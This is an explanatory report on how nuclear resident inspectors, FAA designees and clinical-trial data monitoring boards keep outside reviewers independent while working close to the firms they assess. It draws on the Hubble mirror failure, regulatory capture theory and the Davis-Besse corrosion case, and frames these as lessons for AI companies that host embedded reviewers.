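# Placing independent reviewers close to manufacturers: lessons for AI companies from nuclear inspectors, clinical trial monitors and aviation designees

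## What a reviewer needs to know, and what independence requires

Independent review means having people outside a company judge whether its product is safe or its conduct sound. Governments require it for nuclear plants and aircraft, and many clinical trials have it too, because the public cannot inspect a reactor or a jet engine and the maker has a financial interest in the result. But the maker holds much of the information a reviewer needs. One remedy is to bring the reviewer into the plant or the design team, or to give them access to the trial's confidential data. An embedded reviewer is a person who judges a company's product or conduct while working inside it or with privileged access to it. In 2026, AI companies adopted this approach and began to let members of outside organisations assess their models and practices from inside. The older industries have a much longer record of what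 goes right and wrong.

Independence is the freedom to reach and report an unwelcome finding without losing pay, career, access or standing. Working closely with a company can weaken that freedom, because the company may gain power over any of these.

### Tacit design knowledge

The makers of a complex product have tacit design knowledge, which is what they learned from building it but have not written down, such as why they made a choice or which test result to distrust. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Better record-keeping can capture what people could write down but haven't, but any knowledge that cannot be written down moves only with people who have done the work.

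The Hubble Space Telescope is a good engineering example. NASA launched it in April 1990 and found within two months that it would not focus properly. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the 2.4-metre main mirror very accurately to the wrong shape, with an error ten times the permitted tolerance. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board of investigation, explains how. Opticians shape such a mirror by repeatedly testing it against an optical template. Perkin-Elmer's template came from a reflective null corrector, an instrument whose two small mirrors and lens must be set at precise distances from one another. The lens was about 1.3 mm out of place. Most probably, the operator who set the distance had bounced light off a bare patch on the cap of a measuring rod instead of off the end of the rod. The adjusting screws then could not move the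 lens far enough, so staff added spacers.

Two other instruments at Perkin-Elmer showed the error clearly, but staff discounted both. They regarded the reflective null corrector as "certified" and the other two as "uncertified", although nobody had defined the terms and the board found no record of a certification. Some people in the division that made the mirror remained deeply worried by the mismatch, but their concerns did not reach anyone outside the division. According to testimony, neither NASA's managers nor Perkin-Elmer's own design scientists knew that conflicting data existed.

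An outside reviewer would have learned little from the paperwork. In *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, NASA's companion study of quality control, Rodney writes that the final test data looked "perfect". They did because the mirror matched the faulty template almost exactly. The formal defect reports covered flaws in the glass and its coating, but not in the instruments that measured it. Most of the test procedures did not state what result to expect, so an inexperienced inspector could not have recognised a bad one. Perkin-Elmer had lost the record of the spacers or never filed it. One of the test images that showed the error turned up in 1990 in an employee's notebook.

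An outsider with optical training and the raw data could have caught the mistake by asking for a cross-check between the instruments. Optical consultants whom NASA hired for the investigation concluded that this check would have shown discrepancies too large to ignore. The insiders had relied on an unwritten judgement about which instrument to trust, and that judgement was wrong. NASA's quality inspectors were not optical experts and did not have the data, and a locked door kept them out of the room where Perkin-Elmer assembled the instrument. A reviewer needs to find out what insiders believe about their own tests, and needs enough expertise to question those beliefs.

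Final tests also have limits. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, though the board thought that a much cruder test could have revealed an error this large. Even an affordable test depends on judgements that its result does not show. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks that a jet engine can survive swallowing a bird. Testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so somebody has to decide how it is most likely to break. On most modern engines the critical stress is on the leading edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can move the worst stress elsewhere, for instance to the blade's root. The FAA specifies a bird speed of 200 knots, while critics want 250, the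 maximum permitted airspeed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test less severe, but an airline pilots' association doubts this reasoning.

A pass is only as meaningful as these choices are sound, and the people who know the engine best are usually best placed to make them. Downer reports that people in the industry commonly concede that full compliance with the rules and clean test results do not guarantee a safe aeroplane. Downer concludes from this that a regulator without hands-on familiarity has to rely on people who have it. But the Hubble case suggests that this argument is strongest for subtle faults, and that an independent check of modest accuracy can still expose a gross one.

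### The strands of independence

Independence is easier to judge one aspect at a time, because an arrangement can protect a reviewer in some respects but not in others.

A reviewer's independence depends partly on who employs them. Perkin-Elmer's own quality inspectors reported to the manager of the telescope project, whose schedule a bad finding would have damaged, and the board found no written evidence that they ever protested against being excluded from the test areas. NASA's inspectors had a different employer, but Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers excluded them too, with the agreement of NASA's own project office. A separate employer does little for a reviewer who is denied access. Whoever grants access can also influence a reviewer, who may fear that a harsh report will mean less access next time.

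A reviewer's pay can come from someone other than their employer. A regulator's staff may be public servants while fees from the firms it supervises fund the agency. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator that seemed to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax supervision. Reviewers who hope to be hired by the industry also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this appears in no contract. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

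Independence also depends on who controls the text of the report. A company may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from what a reviewer publishes. The right has legitimate uses, such as protecting trade secrets or security details, but a reviewer who can reach an unwelcome finding and cannot publish it is only partly independent.

The remaining influence on reviewers is the people they live and work among. Rules about whom an inspector eats lunch with or comes to like are hard to write, and some scholars of regulatory capture now think these relationships matter as much as money.

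### Capture, and the trouble with proving it

A reviewer is captured when they serve the interests or adopt the outlook of the party they review. Most of the theory of capture concerns government agencies, but it applies readily to any reviewer who depends on the company they review.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can profit from those powers, for example by having the state keep out new competitors. Holding a public vote on every such favour would be too expensive, so a small group with a lot to gain can often get its way. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal body that then controlled entry to the US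 airline business. It had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

This is material capture, which works through self-interest, such as bribes, an agency's need for funds, pressure from friendly legislators, or the hope of a better-paid job. Kwak also describes cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's view without expecting a reward. People accept a position more readily from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. Kwak cites an experiment in which Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although platoons had been assigned at random. In another study, experimenters awarded "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and people with stars then received better offers in a bargaining game. None of the participants was regulating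 anyone, so applying these results to regulators is an inference.

One of Kwak's anecdotes is closer to embedded review. In 2010, staff from a new US agency for consumer financial protection visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person actually worked for the government agency that regulated the institution. Such agencies typically keep a team on site at large firms.

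Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, however good the story, because a belief always has several possible causes. He grants this to critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Material capture has an evidence problem too. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, complains that people abuse the idea and define it loosely. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence a long-standing open secret in the field.

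Carpenter and Moss also show how weak evidence comes to be accepted as fact. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the volume that contains Kwak's chapter, they discuss an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the federal law on railroad regulation, because the older the regulating commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is only one interested person's prediction. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that others could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They think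 the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, probably comes closest to meeting this standard in the United States, but they have doubts about that case too.

They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Under weak capture, which they expect to be fairly common, industry influence reduces the regulation's benefit but doesn't eliminate it. A reviewer who has been somewhat influenced by the company may therefore still be worth having.

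The definition of capture above is looser than theirs because it doesn't require intent on the company's part, which makes a charge of capture easier to make and harder to refute. Anyone setting up or judging an arrangement will learn more by examining the conditions that make capture likely than by guessing at a reviewer's state of mind. Those conditions, such as contracts, pay, terms of access and length of posting, are mostly documented.

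### Three arrangements and six questions

Three established arrangements bring reviewers close to the companies they review, and each brings them close to something different.

A resident inspector is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee assigned full time to one nuclear plant. The inspector sees how the company runs and maintains the plant, usually long after other people designed it.

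A data safety monitoring board (DSMB) is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's accumulating results and advise whether it should continue. Its members can see unblinded data, which show which treatment each patient received. They learn much more about how a treatment is affecting patients than about how its developers arrived at it.

A designee is a private person or organisation that the FAA authorises to make findings on its behalf. The engineering designees Downer describes are employees of the manufacturer. They work on the same aircraft they assess and usually have 15 to 20 years' experience.

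Of the three, only aviation designees have first-hand knowledge of the design, because the manufacturer pays them to work on it. Resident nuclear inspectors and members of trial monitoring boards can ask about a design and watch how it performs, but they took no part in the choices behind it. An AI company borrowing from these arrangements has to decide which kind of knowledge it wants its reviewers to have, because protections that keep an outsider independent when reading results may do little for an engineer reviewing a colleague's design.

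The Hubble board's advice on quality inspectors supplies part of a common test. It wanted them to have free access to every part of a project, authority to stop work over an unresolved problem, and a route to top management that bypassed the project's own managers. The literature on capture adds money, time and outside scrutiny. Together they give six questions to ask of any arrangement:

1. Who employs the reviewers, and who pays them? The answer should cover the job they are likely to want next.
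2. What can they see? Raw test data and frank conversation with staff count for more than finished documents, and it matters who can withdraw the access.
3. What can they stop? Some reviewers can halt work, while others can only advise.
4. Who receives the report, and can the company change it first?
5. How long do they stay? A short posting may end before the reviewer understands the product, and a long one gives more time to adopt the company's outlook.
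6. Who checks the reviewers? People who have adopted a company's outlook may not notice, so somebody else has to examine their work.

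## Stationing government inspectors at the plant

The NRC's resident inspectors spend their working days inside the plant they oversee and usually live nearby, but they report to one of the agency's regional offices. The programme began in 1978, so there is a long record of what inspectors noticed and missed, and of how the NRC tried to stop them from siding with the companies they watched.

### From travelling inspectors to residents

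Before 1978, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records. As a result, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), the NRC had to place considerable confidence in the competence of reactor owners and in what they said and wrote.

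In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a two-year trial in which it posted two inspectors near reactors, where they could cover four sites between them. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) wrote in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* that inspectors spent more time on site and knew the plants better, and that the trial gave no clear evidence of lost objectivity. With only two inspectors, however, the trial was very unlikely to settle whether the postings affected objectivity.

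The NRC then compared basing an inspector near a cluster of plants, putting one at each plant full time, inspecting around the clock, and adding a permanent monitor in the control room. It chose one full-time inspector per plant, which would more than double the time inspectors spent on site for about 30 percent more money. The agency recognised that this option carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because the inspector would usually deal with the same company every day. The commissioners approved the plan in June 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors began moving to their sites in the summer of 1978.

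After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC came under pressure to expand the programme quickly. In July the commissioners decided to put at least two resident inspectors at most sites. The additional inspectors were mainly to watch work as it happened. Greher and colleagues also considered a second resident the best protection against inspectors losing their objectivity.

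Posting inspectors to plants so quickly caused problems. It left the regional offices short of experienced staff, and GAO warned the NRC against sending out people without enough training. Resident inspectors got seven days on a reactor simulator, while someone training for an operator's licence normally got two to three months. To meet their quotas, some regions let inspectors volunteer for particular plants, so the plants with the worst records did not always get a resident first.

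The NRC could not at first afford two resident inspectors at every site, so in 1981 it settled for at least one. It now has at least two at each plant. According to an NRC backgrounder of December 2022, it had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

### What a resident does

Resident inspectors come from the Navy's nuclear programme, from the industry or straight from college, and most have a degree in engineering or science. After training, they must satisfy an Inspector Qualification Board of at least three people, which tests how they would handle situations they are likely to face. They then take a refresher course every three years on their plant's type of reactor.

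The NRC has not always kept to this order. Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director, reported in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* that vacancies had exceeded the number of qualified candidates. Trainees often went to a plant within six months of joining the agency and finished qualifying there. The NRC has also had difficulty matching inspectors' expertise to plants. In a survey described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, 19 percent of respondents did not feel that the NRC properly considered expertise when it assigned residents. The author, a former NRC instructor, had taught boiling water reactors to a recruit who had 30 years' experience with pressurised water reactors, the other main type.

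Resident inspectors can go anywhere in the plant, including the control room, without an escort. They can retrieve documents themselves and speak directly to the staff responsible. Because the inspectors are always there, the company cannot tidy up before a visit. NASA's quality inspectors at Perkin-Elmer had no such access.

On a typical day, a resident inspector reads the operators' log, watches the operators run the reactor, walks through parts of the plant and observes a test or repair of important equipment. The inspector also asks employees about safety concerns, which they can also raise as allegations, and checks whether the company has fixed the problems it has recorded. If there is an incident, the inspector gives the NRC its first assessment. Residents do some inspections at night or at weekends.

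In the programme's first year, resident inspectors spent a little over half their working time on inspection, about twice the regional inspectors' share. Paperwork took much of the rest. Some residents spent six to eight hours a week collecting their post, because the NRC feared that the company might tamper with confidential letters delivered to the plant.

Because no resident is an expert in everything, regional offices send specialists in fields such as welding, radiation protection and security. These specialists see many plants, so they can compare them more easily than a resident who sees only one. GAO supported the resident programme in 1979 but called the regional inspections vital and urged the NRC not to weaken them.

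### From an observation to a graded finding

Since 2000 the NRC has inspected plants under its Reactor Oversight Process. An inspector who sees a problem raises it with the company, which must correct any violation, however small. The inspector then decides whether the issue is "more than minor". If it is, it goes into a public report with a colour showing its safety significance. Green means very low significance, and White, Yellow and Red mean increasingly high significance. Potentially serious findings get a detailed risk evaluation.

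The NRC uses the colours to decide how to respond, taking stronger action as a plant's results worsen. This can include shutting the plant down (NRC, 2000).

In the late summer of 2000, resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reported that an operator had failed to close a drain valve, which left a backup pump for feeding water to the steam generators out of action for about a week. The NRC rated the finding Green, at the lower end of the scale, and issued no formal citation (NRC, 2000).

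The grading depends partly on who does it. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, wrote that NRC regions once differed widely in how many Green findings they recorded. The gap peaked in 2013 and narrowed after the agency trained inspectors to apply the "more than minor" test more consistently, but King still considered the test open to subjective interpretation.

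### Who pays, and who can stop the reactor

The inspected companies pay much of the cost. A letter to the NRC published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) refers to service fees and annual fees, and to some costs that the law excludes from recovery. But the fees give a company no direct hold over the resident inspector at its plant, because the government collects the money and sets inspectors' pay, and a plant owner cannot take its fees to a more lenient nuclear regulator.

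Inspectors' future employment is a weaker point in this arrangement. NRC rules from the early 1980s barred inspectors from seeking work with a company while representing the NRC in dealings with it, but many residents have skills that the industry wants. Only one of the 17 residents who left the NRC in fiscal year 1997 retired, and Callan did not report where the others went.

A resident inspector has no authority to run the reactor. Nobody GAO interviewed in 1979 thought a resident should ever take the controls, because the company's operators had far better training. NRC officials disagreed about whether a resident who saw a safety valve wrongly open during an accident should speak up or only observe. The power to order a shutdown belongs to the agency. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that the NRC can use it if a plant is not meeting its licence conditions and poses an undue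 risk to the public. A resident's influence therefore depends on whether people elsewhere in the NRC receive and understand what the resident reports.

### Keeping residents objective

The NRC's early conduct code required resident inspectors to be careful about whom their families socialised with, which clubs their wives joined and who their children's best friends were. This could isolate inspectors in a small town, where plant employees might be the only people with a similar background. GAO expected the isolation to make recruitment harder but still thought a strict code necessary. It worried that an inspector who stayed long enough might come to feel part of the plant, take outsiders' questions as criticism of the inspector's own work, and defend the plant.

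GAO's November 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* reproduces the NRC's more detailed rules. Inspectors could not accept meals from a company, though they could eat a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. They could not go out to eat with its staff even if they paid for themselves, and they could not own shares in nuclear companies. The rules forbade ordinary friendships only if they created a conflict of interest. Today the NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and inspectors must disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors.

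Supervisors had to visit each site at least once a quarter and review every inspector's objectivity in writing once a year. Each resident inspector also had to spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant. Supervisors looked for patterns, such as whether an inspector checked what the company said, or whether the inspector used hostile or defensive language about the company.

Some of the criteria for objectivity measured agreement with the NRC. One was whether an inspector "supports the final decisions of NRC management for each event", and another was whether the inspector generally agreed with regional managers about how serious an event was. A resident inspector who thought the agency too lenient could have scored badly on both. These criteria might have caught an inspector who had grown too close to the company, but they offered little protection to one who disagreed with the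 NRC.

The NRC also had trouble judging residents' objectivity from the number of violations they reported. In 1979 one resident had reported 14 violations in a year and another only two. One official speculated that low numbers meant residents were losing their objectivity, while another thought they might be passing violations to regional inspectors to record. GAO could not tell what a high or low number meant, because the NRC had not defined what it expected inspections to achieve. A separate headquarters team was supposed to check inspectors' objectivity, but in about two years it had evaluated management at only five sites, none of which had a resident.

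### The dispute over forced relocation

The NRC's most disputed safeguard was a limit on how long a resident inspector could stay at one plant. The agency has changed the limit repeatedly.

| Introduced | Longest stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the programme | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and relocation costs |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's recommendation |
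| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh view of the plant |
| Fiscal year 1998 | 7 years, as a pilot | To save relocation money |

GAO argued against forced moves in its 1983 report. The NRC had estimated that a resident inspector would lose an average of $7,700 on each move, because federal allowances did not cover the full cost of selling one home and buying another. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to move under the five-year rule, for fear that many would resign. When it began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, the share of reactor operations inspectors leaving each year had risen from 3.5 percent to 17 percent, and most of those who left had received notice of a posting or expected one.

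The NRC also loses knowledge when a resident inspector moves to another plant. Plants differ in design and operating procedures, and most of the residents GAO interviewed said they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new one. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, and these patterns pointed to deeper problems. An inspector's successor cannot learn all of this from the files. Under a five-year limit, a resident who needs two years to learn the plant works at full effectiveness for only three.

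GAO found little evidence of the harm the limit was meant to prevent. The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, though GAO noted that its tests were limited. In one case the agency suspended an inspector for 30 days for accepting free tickets from a utility employee, but he worked from a regional office, not as a resident. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator had identified no potential cases of lost objectivity.

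None of this proves that long stays are harmless, because a regulator with weak tests will find few cases and nobody compared the findings of long-serving and newly arrived residents at similar plants. GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them and rely more on other checks that some regions already used, such as a new supervisor every three years, monthly visits from the regional office and two-week assignments at other plants. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary assignments. One explained that inspectors can judge how clean a plant should be only if they have seen other plants.

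The NRC dropped the fixed limit in January 1984 but brought back a five-year limit in 1988. By 1997 it was preparing to try a seven-year limit. Callan wrote that experience showed the five-year rule had helped residents stay objective, but gave no measurements to support this. The pressure for a longer limit came from the budget, since suspending the five-year rule for two years would save $1.75 million. The agency treated the suspension as a chance to test longer stays.

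Callan's figures suggest that residents were leaving too soon more often than they were staying too long. In November 1997 junior residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1, so many were probably still learning their plants. The programme lost 22 percent of its residents that fiscal year, twice the rate of three years earlier, and advertisements for vacancies drew almost no applicants from inside the NRC. The agency was already paying residents on a higher scale and offering relocation bonuses of 10 to 25 percent of salary. The maximum stay at one plant is still seven years.

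### What happened at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the vertical tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew the repair machine, the nozzle tipped over. Next to it they found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. It went all the way through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The lining was not designed for that purpose, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and a failure of the backup systems would probably then have led to a meltdown.

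The cause was boric acid, which operators of this type of reactor add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through cracks in the nozzle and turned to steam, and the acid it left behind ate into the steel. The corrosion had probably gone on for several years while NRC resident inspectors were working at the plant.

According to GAO, the residents knew of some of the signs, including boric acid deposits on the vessel lid and air monitors clogged with the same material. GAO's report includes a picture of rust and acid on the lid that a resident saw during the refuelling shutdown of 2000. But the residents did not know that such deposits could point to a serious problem, and they did not fully report what they had seen to colleagues who might have known. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted on a fuller report only if it had considered the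 signs a significant safety concern.

The NRC's Inspector General, whose office audits the agency independently, investigated the same shutdown in an inquiry that the NRC released in October 2003. In a later memorandum, the office noted that the resident inspector had reported some adverse information. The inquiry had also found that headquarters had not told the regional offices about requirements it placed on plants in letters to the industry. The Inspector General agreed that this was an "institutional failure" of the whole NRC, not only its inspection programme. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) accepted on behalf of NRC staff that the agency's programmes needed improvement. The Inspector General replied that the NRC had concentrated on boric acid and had not dealt with the broader communication failures.

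Other parts of the NRC already had much of the information that the residents lacked. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that the damage was preventable. In 1993 the agency and the industry had considered whether leaking nozzles could corrode a vessel lid, and decided that severe damage was unlikely because workers walking through the plant would notice a leak in time. Later tests indicated that boric acid solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year, enough to get through a lid like Davis-Besse's in less than two years. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but most did not. The task force blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up earlier leaks, and the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention. It also faulted the NRC for assessing the plant without using information it already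 had.

The NRC consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the lid was probably corroding. GAO found that this rating led to fewer inspections and fewer questions.

Headquarters then made a separate decision, which no resident controlled, to let Davis-Besse delay an inspection. After dangerous cracks were found in another plant's nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse would have had to shut down to do this, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. By late November, the operators of every other reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracks of some kind. The NRC began preparing an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002 with extra precautions.

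GAO concluded that the NRC's process for this decision lacked credibility. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it borrowed guidance written for changes to an operating licence and did not always follow it. NRC staff initially found that the plant did not meet several of the safety factors. The agency did not document how this finding changed, and it did not explain its decision for more than a year. The NRC underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepts.

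People disagree about whether managers overruled the engineers. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), the critic David Lochbaum said that senior regulators had overridden staff concerns. An NRC official replied that the staff had unanimously agreed that running the plant until 16 February posed no safety problem, and that the agency would have closed it immediately if it had known about the hole. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because there was so little documentation.

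The residents could go where they liked and saw the deposits, but they lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret them. Neither GAO's account nor the task force's suggests that they kept quiet to protect the company. Similarly, staff working on the Hubble mirror had test results that showed the fault but did not trust them. A resident who knew more about corrosion, or could directly consult someone who did, would have been more likely to raise the alarm, so rotating inspectors would have helped only if the next one knew more.

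The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required plants to examine their vessel lids more thoroughly and trained inspectors about boric acid. GAO still thought that the NRC had no adequate way to detect early signs of declining safety. It recommended that the NRC develop one and write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC rejected both recommendations.

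### The inspection cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is making the largest change to its Reactor Oversight Process since the system began. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to make its inspections more efficient. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on nuclear companies. From 1 July 2025, inspectors had to complete only the minimum number of checks under each procedure. Previously they had aimed for an average number. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a much broader revision, which the NRC sometimes calls "rebaselining".

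King estimated that the combined changes, including a separate plan for security inspections, would cut routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Hours spent on reactor safety would fall by 30 percent and those on emergency preparedness by 56 percent. The commissioners approved the security plan on 3 April 2026, and the NRC expects security inspections to need about half the resources they did before.

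Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but their own routine inspections fall by a net 232 hours a year. Instead, they will help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to carry out, and will fill in when the NRC needs extra inspectors. The guarantee of two residents covers only today's large reactors, and the NRC has not decided whether new types of reactor will have any.

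Specialist engineering inspections shrink most. They had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. NRC staff proposed 175 hours a year, but the commissioners wanted the 175-hour inspection only once every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old level. Staff also wanted to end the routine team inspections that check how companies find and correct their own problems, and give that work to resident inspectors, but the commissioners kept a smaller version every three years. King's 38 percent estimate came before both changes, though NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still uses it.

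The threshold for a public finding is also rising. An issue will generally count as "more than minor" only if it has had an actual effect, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or a safety system that could not work. A problem that might later make equipment less reliable will normally count as minor. Companies must still correct minor violations, but the public will see fewer of them. King's paper refers to a formal internal dissent on this change. Its sign-off page marks the NRC's Midwestern region, which oversees Davis-Besse, as "non-concur". The NRC has not published the dissent.

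The agency bases its case on 25 years of improving results. Events that could have led to serious accidents have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have averaged about half their rate in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The yearly average of findings worse than Green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, though looser security thresholds explain part of that drop. NRC chairman Ho Nieh, who according to Power Magazine once worked as a resident inspector, said in a press release that the changes "right-size our oversight program".

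These figures are good evidence that plants run better than they did in 2000, but they are weaker evidence that plants would run as well with far less inspection, because the improvement happened under nearly the old number of inspection hours. King acknowledged that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours effective oversight needs. The same paper lists drawbacks of not having large inspection teams: the NRC may miss hidden faults and may be slower to spot the early causes of declining safety. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

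The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the evidence but needed specialists to interpret it. Under the approved changes, residents will do more of the specialists' work. The commissioners ordered extra training for residents, which should help, but a generalist who has taken a short course still knows less than a welding or corrosion expert. The changes also reduce the hours for checking boric acid corrosion, based on inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance.

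The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency's staff had shrunk by about 500 in the two years to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The commissioners also want regional inspectors to learn licensing work, as the agency shifts its resources from overseeing plants to approving new ones.

On 18 September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that handle the NRC's budget, wrote to Nieh about the changes. They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms, which also include looser radiation rules. They asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make room for this work, and what would make it restore a requirement it had removed. They also requested copies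 of all staff dissents.

In March, the commissioners had ordered reviews of the new system, with the main one due by December 2028, and said the NRC could adjust inspections again if it saw a significant decline in safety performance. At Davis-Besse, however, the NRC's ratings stayed good while the acid was eating through the steel.

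## Giving outside experts sole sight of the results

A resident inspector can walk almost anywhere in a nuclear plant, but the company can see everything the inspector sees and usually understands it better. Members of a clinical trial's data safety monitoring board (DSMB) may never visit a participating hospital or the laboratory that developed the drug. But during the trial they know, and the company does not, whether patients on the new treatment are doing better or worse than the others.

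A trial's sponsor is the company or other body that runs it and usually pays for it. Most large trials assign patients to treatments at random. One group gets the new treatment and the other gets an existing one or a placebo. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is getting which treatment, because knowing could change how they behave and what symptoms they report. The board can see unblinded data, which show which treatment each patient is getting.

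### Why trials needed outsiders

Trials of treatments for serious illness can last for years. In that time, a harmful drug can kill many of the people taking it, or patients in the comparison group can go without a very effective one. So somebody has to check the results before the trial ends.

In May 1967 a group of outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed, in what became known as the Greenberg Report, that a formal committee check a clinical trial's results while the trial was under way. According to *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for sponsors, the advisers thought these checks were essential for patients' safety. But they doubted that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could be fully objective about bad news from it. The Food and Drug Administration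 (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, later adopted much the same reasoning.

Government bodies were the first to use these boards, mostly in large trials of treatments meant to prevent deaths or heart attacks. Drug companies rarely used them until the 1990s. They began using them partly because they were running more trials with death as an outcome, and partly because they ran some trials jointly with government agencies that required a board.

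Most clinical trials do not need a monitoring board. The FDA recommends a board for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, and for some others in which patients are especially vulnerable or the treatment may be toxic. A board adds cost and complexity, and a short trial may finish before the board has time to act. If a short trial is dangerous enough to need a board, the sponsor can build in pauses so that members can review the results from one group of patients before the next group enrols.

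Other groups also oversee a trial, but none of them normally sees results by treatment group. An ethics committee approves the plan and can respond to new information, though it may be responsible for only one hospital. A steering committee, which often includes the sponsor's staff, manages the trial, and site monitors check hospitals' records. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace the 2006 guidance, notes that the monitoring board is often the only group with unblinded data on both safety and effectiveness.

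### Choosing the members and writing the charter

The sponsor or its steering committee usually picks the board. Three members can be enough, though a long or complicated trial may need more in case some leave or miss meetings. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who knows how to analyse results that are still coming in. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist. Some boards include a person with the disease or a close relative of one. This member is not a participant in the trial, because a participant might behave differently after seeing the results.

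The sponsor also pays the members for their time and expenses, and the FDA acknowledges that boards are therefore "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". It tries to limit members' other ties, saying they should generally have no continuing financial relationship with the company apart from their fee, and no other part in running the trial. The FDA's draft would extend the financial restriction to the sponsor's direct competitors.

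Doctors enrolling patients in the trial should not sit on its board. If they saw an early trend, they might recruit different patients or watch some of them more closely. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatments, or people whose relationships with the sponsor's staff could affect their objectivity. This advice partly addresses the cultural capture that Kwak described, but a sponsor choosing its own reviewers has little reason to screen out people who are sympathetic to it.

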